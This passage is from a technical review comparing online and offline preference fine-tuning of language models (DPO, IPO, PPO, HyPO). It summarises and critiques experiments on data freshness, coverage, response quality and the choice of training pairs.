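Online training also takes more computing time, so comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps would be misleading. Tang and colleagues instead compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They used the golden model to measure win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, which had been trained online with the golden model as its judge.

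The online method used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned on summarisation. The researchers tried three learning rates, three values of β and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 steps for the offline method and pooled the results, so offline training had more chances to do well.

The experiments used four datasets of Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues, Anthropic's harmless dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. On all four, both methods' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The online policy generally did better at the same KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference between the peaks was large for summaries and helpful dialogues and smaller for harmless dialogues and Chatbot Arena.

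Fresh responses can therefore help without any new human judgements, although they don't prevent over-optimisation. The proxy became less accurate as the policy's responses became less like the proxy's training pairs, which probably contributed to the online decline.

The methods still differed in where their labels came from. The online policy learned from the proxy model's labels and the offline policy from the golden model's, so some advantage of the proxy's labels could explain the result.

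### The same responses in a different order

In an online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, the policy generates 128,000 pairs, spread across every stage of its training. This variety alone might explain the advantage of online training. To test that, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them as a fixed dataset.

Replaying the pairs in their original order essentially repeats the online run, since the policy starts from the same point and makes the same updates. The training statistics of the two runs matched to within about 0.1%. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the new policy saw the same responses and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training and clearly worse than the online policy. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the policy trained on shuffled pairs nearly matched the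 online policy.

This is the study's most informative experiment because it also tests whether the proxy's labels were the main advantage. If they were, they should have helped in any order. Unlike the shuffled run, the online policy trained on pairs that resembled its current output. A pair from late in the online run compares two responses that the starting model would rarely write, so changing their relative probability early in training may have little effect on what the policy writes. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses from a slightly older policy work almost as well as new ones.

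Poor responses in the original dataset could also have limited offline training. To test this, the researchers had the fully trained online policy write both responses to each prompt and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model.

Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of the theory behind IPO, which they take to predict that the trained policy will beat the source of its data. They blame the theory's assumption that the source could produce every possible response. But IPO's objective includes a KL penalty, so it doesn't guarantee this improvement even if the assumption holds. A policy that copied the source would win half the comparisons, which adds 0.5 to the objective. With β at 0.1, the penalty cancels that gain once the source's KL divergence from the starting model reaches 5. Beyond that, the best policy under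 this objective may be worse than the source.

Offline training did much better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. The researchers created datasets that paired responses from the starting model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps, or responses from step 800 with responses from step 4,000. Making the two responses more different didn't help by itself. The original dataset was also hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had trained on both responses in every pair and so wrote similar ones.

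A developer who can't run online training can therefore still gain by having the starting model write the response pairs. Rashidinejad and Tian's results with DPO also suggest this, although both the labels and the responses may have differed in their comparison.

### Better at ranking pairs, worse at writing

A policy can also act as a classifier, by predicting that response A is better than B whenever h is positive. Tang and colleagues considered whether offline policies do worse because they are less accurate classifiers than the proxy. The proxy reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on the responses that the online policy wrote.

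But among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies classified fewer than 50% of the fixed pairs correctly, yet they wrote better responses than offline policies that classified 60% to 70% correctly. No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

The fixed pairs are a poor test of an online policy because its training pairs change as the policy changes, and its loss does not reward ranking old responses correctly. Offline training does reward this, but it lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the fixed pairs more than the other methods did. Furuta and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch between how well a model predicts preferences and how well it writes.

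### Copying the winners and using larger policies

IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which raise the probability of one response relative to another. To test whether this caused the gap, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. The online version still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where the offline version matched or slightly beat it.

With this loss, the order of the data no longer mattered, and offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training. A likely reason is that copying a good response raises its probability directly, whatever the policy currently generates. A contrastive loss only sets the response's probability relative to another's, and the policy may generate neither.

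The researchers then trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. On two of three tasks, results with shuffled data were closer to the online results when the policy was larger. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but more slowly. This trend is weak evidence about much larger models, because the larger policies were trained for fewer steps with smaller batches, and the largest was the same size as the golden judge.

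### When the best responses are rare

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined when fresh responses are worth generating. They separated two features of training: sampling from the current policy, and pushing down the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient. Offline DPO has only the negative gradient, fine-tuning on the best of several new responses has only the sampling, and online DPO has both.

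The researchers' clearest tests based the true reward on response length so that they could calculate it. In one task, shorter responses were always better, but the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the starting model already produced often. For each task, a reward model learned the preference from pairs of responses.

Tajwar and colleagues first varied how many responses the policy wrote before each round of updates. With a larger batch, the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Larger batches slowed learning for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, when short responses were best, but made almost no difference when responses of average length were. Fresh sampling also helped in a third task. Short responses were again best, but the researchers had shortened 95% of the responses in the preference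 data, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's output.

The negative gradient helped under the same conditions. DPO beat fine-tuning on only the winning responses in both tasks that rewarded short responses, and the two methods performed similarly when the task rewarded average lengths. Online DPO, which combines fresh responses with a negative gradient, learned faster and ended with better results than methods with only one of these features, but only when the best responses were rare.

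Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to how quickly each method can shift probability between responses. Fine-tuning on winners tends to raise the probability of all good responses together. Sampling from the policy and lowering the probability of bad responses each concentrate probability on a few good ones, which is faster when those start out rare. This might explain why the gap between online and offline training differed across the four datasets Tang and colleagues used, but neither group measured how likely the starting models were to write the best responses on those datasets.

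When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B with DPO, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' runs. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the larger model could distinguish the responses more easily, partly because the responses came from models of very different ability.

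They also tested how often training can reuse a fresh response. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Fine-tuning on the best responses improved with a second pass and got worse with many more. PPO limits the damage from reuse by ignoring responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them, a check that ordinary DPO lacks.

### Responses that the data don't cover

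Coverage theory explains the gap by what happens to responses missing from the data. If the reference model wrote the pairs, coverage depends on the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is large for responses that the policy writes often and the reference model rarely writes. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO need a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

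The first condition is extremely hard for a language model to meet. If the reference model gives each token of a 50-token response a 1% chance, the whole response has a probability of 10^−100. A policy that always wrote that response would have a ratio of 10^100.

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show how DPO can fail. The reference model writes A and B but never C, and the implied rewards that DPO learns for A and B are both 0.1 too low. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its lowest. But the policy writes A and B less often than it should, and the missing probability goes to C, which no one has judged. C gets about 10% of the probability when β is 1, and 63% when β is 0.1.

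Reinforcement learning can correct this error because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, while an offline loss is calculated only on A and B. When the policy writes C, the penalty is large because the reference model gives C a low probability.

The guarantee for reinforcement learning depends on the reward model giving scores within a fixed range. If scores lie between −R and R, the best policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 100 when R is 5 and β is 0.1. A policy can change a lot within that limit, and the ratio can still be very large for individual responses. The theory explains why online training should be safer but doesn't predict by how much.

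To test the idea, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and calculated it on new responses from the policy. Their method, HyPO, doesn't need anyone to judge those responses. They trained Pythia models for one pass through the TL;DR summarisation data and averaged the results over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
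| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The policies moved less and wrote better summaries, though the smaller model's gain is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, HyPO achieved a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. Fresh responses can therefore help even without preference labels. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries, so limiting how far the policy moves probably isn't the only advantage of online training.

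This theory treats coverage as fixed, but online training can improve it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in rounds. If each batch is large enough, every round moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. The paper proves that a learner limited to responses from the starting model can need exponentially more data because it can't improve its data in this way.

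### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether a policy's own responses have any special value. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. The researchers prove that online and offline training should produce the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and both procedures reach their exact optima.

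In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO did better than offline DPO when they trained Pythia models on TL;DR. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. In a single online round, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. GPT-4o picked the online policy's summaries more often, by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the human data or only part of it. A second pass of offline DPO didn't close the gap, but an online round improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

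They propose that judging responses well is simpler to learn than writing them well. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than solving one, and recognising a good summary may be easier than writing one. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model can find a good rule from limited data. Online training then only has to find a policy that satisfies that rule, whereas offline training has to choose among all the policies that fit the preference pairs, most of which don't correspond to any simple rule.

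Some of their evidence supports this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models were also better than DPO policies at predicting verdicts on new pairs and at picking good summaries from the policy's output.

The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. When Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, an online round improved the offline policy by only about one percentage point. In a separate test, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model could apply this metric perfectly only if it had memorized every human summary. The online round brought no improvement in this test.

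Both results fit the theory, but they don't rule out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that failed to learn the metric would give poor guidance whatever caused the failure, including a lack of data.

In a further test related to the ablations of Tang and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues had the starting model write all the offline pairs and GPT-4o label them. One online round from the same starting model did no better than offline DPO, because both methods were learning from the same kind of responses. But an online round that started from the DPO policy still improved it. Fresh responses seem to matter most once the policy has moved away from the source of the fixed ones.

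The difference between judging and writing doesn't explain the shuffling experiment by itself. The online and shuffled runs used the same labels from the same judge, so the same simple rule was available in both. The policy that training produces depends on the order of the data, even if the information in the data may not.

### Later tests and newer models

Tang and colleagues labeled pairs with a golden model that always chose the same winner for a given pair, whereas people disagree about many pairs. The study therefore doesn't show how much fresh responses help when each label records one person's choice and others would choose differently. The golden and proxy models were also both T5 models, which may have made the golden model's preferences easier to learn. The researchers evaluated on training prompts, and they acknowledge that they didn't test state-of-the-art models; T5 is now several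 generations old.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, repeated the comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data with a Mistral 7B model as the golden judge. DPO in three rounds again beat offline DPO. This comparison is newer, but its policies were still old, small models (Pythia with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters).

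They attribute much of the gap to the separate preference model, which matched the golden judge's probabilities better than the DPO policy did. This comparison may exaggerate the preference model's advantage, because their printed formula for the policy's implied probability is σ(h), without β. If they used that formula with β at 0.1, a policy that had correctly learned a 70/30 preference would appear to assign 99.98% probability to the preferred response.

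Zhang and colleagues propose using the preference model's probabilities as soft labels for the fixed pairs. They report that this performs about as well as DPO in three rounds and reduces training time by about 42%. This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment, in which the proxy's labels helped little without fresh responses. But the proxy's labels showed only which response won, while soft labels also show how strongly the preference model favoured it. DPO in three rounds also trains on older responses than a method that generates new ones at every step, so it is easier to match.

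Other recent tests found no advantage for online training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of cross-lingual tuning on a model's own generations, used the same external reward model to score responses for offline and online DPO. The offline version improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more. The researchers attribute the online result to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, but noisy updates could also have kept the policy from learning much.

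The reward model may also need updating as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model to label pairs for Qwen2.5-3B and compared online with offline training. It warns that the method may work less well online unless the weak model keeps learning from the policy's new responses. That would require new judgements from a more reliable source, which Tang and colleagues did not need in their experiment.

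## One model gains from its own responses, another loses

Whether a model learns more from its own responses or from fixed ones can depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on preference pairs of both kinds. One model gained three times as much from its own responses as from fixed ones, another gained less than half as much, and the weakest got slightly worse.

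### Two rounds in every order

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences, was the strongest of the three. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, had received only supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning until the researchers trained it on the same dialogues used for Zephyr.

The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by several other language models. For the fresh pairs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt before each round. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled both sets, so a change of annotator can't explain the results, though it could explain those of Guo and colleagues. Each round was one pass through about 61,000 pairs with β set to 0.01, and the reference was the model as it stood at the start of the round.

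The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

| Training | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses than from the fixed pairs. Zephyr gained more from the fixed pairs at first, but after one round on them, a round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, against 23.8% for a second round on the fixed pairs. Phi-2 did slightly better with the fixed pairs in every comparison. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and all of Phi-2's results lie within 2.3 points of each other.

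The best version of Zephyr also wrote answers three times as long as the original's. When asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the original answered "Red", while the trained version listed ten kinds of dress and described each. The benchmark adjusts for length, but this may not remove the whole effect.

### Diversity first, then quality

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the annotator's preferences and rarely writes a good response, so it needs pairs that cover a wide range of responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality responses, which it can now write itself. On this account, Llama began in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and training on the fixed pairs moved Zephyr from the first to the second.

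The researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, to separate the effects of these properties from the effect of who wrote the responses. They measured diversity as the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. This difference stayed near zero for Llama's pairs and varied widely for UltraFeedback's. Llama's responses were better, though. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly chosen Llama response to UltraFeedback's winning response 59% of the time.

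In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr only to 13.5%, about as far as Zephyr's own responses did. After a round on the fixed pairs, Llama's pairs raised it to 29.3%. The first-round result is good evidence that better responses don't automatically make better training data. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that responses from a much better policy barely improved their starting model. But the first-round result doesn't show that diversity made the difference, because UltraFeedback's pairs also differ from Llama's in quality, style and number of authors.

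A simpler explanation for the second-round results is that a second round on the fixed pairs apparently repeated the same responses and labels, since the paper describes only one set of pairs. The fixed pairs added 12.7 points to Zephyr's win rate in the first round, but only 3.0 in the second if Zephyr had already trained on them. If Zephyr had trained on its own responses in the first round instead, the fixed pairs were still new to it and added 8.5 points in the second. For Llama, the corresponding gains were 3.1, 0.1 and 2.3.

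Percentage points also make Zephyr's change look larger than it was, since a rise from 8% to 14% is harder to achieve than one from 21% to 27%. The next table shows how many times each round multiplied the odds of winning:

| Model at the start of the round | Zephyr, fixed | Zephyr, own | Llama, fixed | Llama, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| After fixed pairs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
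| After own responses | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

A round of training on its own responses multiplied either model's odds by 1.5 to 1.9, regardless of earlier training. Llama's pairs multiplied Zephyr's odds by a similarly steady 1.8 in the first round and 1.6 in the second. Only the effect of the fixed pairs changed much. Zephyr may therefore have already learned most of what it could from the fixed pairs, rather than become better able to learn from its own responses. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt and the fixed pairs used two, so the researchers could have tested this by training Zephyr for a second round on the other two.

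### A score for choosing the data

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the model writes two responses, and PairRM compares each of them with each of the two fixed responses. If the model's own responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them. The check costs about 3% as much as one pass of training. (A caption in the paper defines the score as the share won by the fixed responses, but the algorithm and the results make sense only if it is the share won by the model's own.)

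The derivation starts from an ideal distribution, in which the difference in log-probability between two responses equals the log-odds of the annotator's preference. The better source of training data is the one whose ranking of responses is closer to this distribution's. Sun and colleagues then assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, which held in 84% to 97% of the comparisons they checked for the trained models. This assumption reduces the calculation to counting how often the annotator prefers one source's responses to the other's. The resulting score doesn't measure diversity, even though it is used to find the boundary of a stage supposedly defined by diversity.

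The scores matched the better choice of data at eight of the nine starting points in the first table. They were 0.62 to 0.69 for Llama and 0.23 to 0.25 for Phi-2, while Zephyr's rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after training on the fixed pairs. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses, which scored 0.58 even though training on the fixed pairs then added 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for its own responses. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons with the fixed ones. But PairRM, the judge that defines quality in their method, had preferred Zephyr's responses.

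The researchers derived the two stages from these same results, so agreement with them is weak evidence of predictive power. Their runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia 6.9B are a fairer test. The score predicted that fixed pairs would do better at all six starting points, and they did, although by no more than 0.6 points for Pythia. The researchers did not test the opposite prediction, that a model's own responses would do better, on any new model. When they changed the loss to SLiC, the score predicted that Llama would do better with its own responses after a round of training on fixed pairs, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

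A cruder rule, which chooses fixed pairs until a model's win rate passes 17% and the model's own responses after that, fits better. It is right at all 15 starting points tested with DPO. Because the rule was chosen after seeing the results, it proves nothing about other models, but it shows that even a simple threshold can fit these results, so fitting them is weak evidence for a theory. For now, the stages describe a pattern in five models, and the score is a low-compute heuristic for comparing response quality.

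### The quality of the preferred response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that how well DPO works depends largely on the quality of the winning response. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then paired responses of different ranks.

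Before training on pairs of responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, the model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 12.7%. Training raised it to 25.8% when the fourth-ranked response was the winner and the worst was the loser, and to 36.5% when the best response replaced the fourth-ranked one as the winner. Keeping the best response as the winner but using the second-ranked one as the loser lowered the result only to 33.6%.

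Improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues varied one at a time. Better preferred responses with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points, while a wider gap with the same preferred responses added about 1.

This view explains much of what Sun and colleagues found, because Llama wrote better responses than the models behind UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 wrote worse ones. But it doesn't explain why Zephyr initially learned less from Llama's responses than from UltraFeedback's worse ones.

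Another experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that response quality isn't all that matters. When they mixed in 10% of pairs with the model's own responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average score of the preferred responses stayed the same. When the preferred responses were worse, the same change added only 2 points. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's own responses amplify good data but can't replace it.

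Their theory treats the two sides more evenly than their conclusion does. If winners and losers are independent draws from the distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO optimum is proportional to

π₀(y) × (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β)

This formula gives winners and losers equal and opposite effects, and it assumes an unlimited supply of pairs. But in a fixed dataset where each response appears once, the ratio is infinite for every winner and zero for every loser, which is the familiar problem with hard labels.

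Pan and colleagues also claim that online DPO "effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses". They prove this for a special case in which the winners come from a fixed source and only the losers come from the current policy. When margins are small, the factor 1 − σ(βh) is close to one half for every pair. The losers' contributions to the gradient then cancel on average, because the policy's probabilities sum to one and so the average gradient of log π over its own responses is zero. The remaining gradient makes the winners more likely and applies a weak KL penalty.

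Their experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fixed winners and fresh losers reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same winners reached 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, the two methods reached 19.0% and 18.7%.

In Guo and colleagues' online DPO, however, the policy generates both responses and the annotator picks the winner, so there is no fixed set of winners to copy. *CroCo* cites the theorem to help explain why online DPO did no better than offline DPO in its test, but the theorem doesn't cover that test, because the policy generated all the responses.

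Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on Pan and colleagues' paper, offer a related theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They consider a policy that can adjust each response separately. For such a policy, one DPO step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning its comparisons is higher than the policy implies, and lowers it if the true chance is lower. A good response can therefore lose probability if the policy overrates it.

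In a simplified model where each response is a single number, they also show that using the best of several samples raises the upper limit on the gradient's size, especially when the policy is far from its target. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, and the gains in their language-model test were small. A policy trained with the winners replaced by the best of the model's own responses won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The policy from a second round won 52.1% against the first-round policy and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. The new winners were both better and self-generated, so the test can't show how much each property contributed to the gains.

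### Pairs from weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, so the winner's quality doesn't set a ceiling. They removed responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

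Pan and colleagues' formula shows how this is possible. Suppose the reference model writes a good response half the time, but only 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers in the data are good. Copying the winners would lower the model's share of good responses to 30%. With β at 1, the optimal DPO policy writes good responses 79% of the time, because they are three times as common among winners as among losers. That share approaches 100% as β gets smaller.

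The same mechanism can move a policy far beyond what the labels support. Geng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model initially wrote 5.9 headings on average, and supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses reduced this to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in its own heading, although the labels recorded only that three headings were better than two.

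In a larger experiment, they paired responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with responses from the 1.5-billion one, and always labelled the larger model's response as the winner. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs, although the larger Qwen model was no stronger than the model being trained. On a suite of 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used responses from models with around 70 billion parameters and judgements from GPT-4o.

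Geng and colleagues conclude that the winner only has to be about as good as the starting model, and that beyond this point the size of the gap between winner and loser matters most. Pan and colleagues trained the same starting model and found that the gap mattered little. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference. Geng and colleagues averaged over tests that included maths and general knowledge. In Pan and colleagues' results, the UltraFeedback mixtures differed by only 2 to 3 points on maths and knowledge tests, but by much more on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers. Even on AlpacaEval, training on the pairs with the poorest winners doubled the starting model's win rate.

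### The same pipeline with another model's responses

*CroCo* directly tested whether it matters which model wrote the responses. In the main experiment, EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and trained EuroLLM on those.

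When the researchers trained EuroLLM on all seven languages together, its own responses raised its benchmark scores by 0.4 points on average, and aya's responses raised them by 0.2. EuroLLM's own responses did better in five languages, and aya's did better in Danish and Italian. The largest difference came from training on Italian alone, where a gain of 3.6 points became a loss of 0.5, but the Italian score comes from only three test sets. The researchers call the overall difference a sharp contrast, though most of the changes are a point or less.

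They also conclude that the origin of the responses, not their quality, caused the difference, but their experiment didn't hold quality constant. The reward model scored aya's responses lower in every language. Supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses left EuroLLM's average unchanged when EuroLLM had generated them and lowered it by 6.8 points when aya had. The researchers also sampled from aya at a much lower temperature, which makes responses less varied, so aya's winners and losers may have been more alike. DPO did no harm even with such poor winners, which further supports Geng and colleagues.

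Sun and colleagues' second round comes closer to a fair comparison. After training on the fixed pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and 8.6 from Llama's, although Llama had the higher win rate, 24.6% to Zephyr's 20.8%. This suggests that a model's own responses have some value beyond their quality. But the advantage depends on adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, both versions of Zephyr won about 37% of their comparisons.
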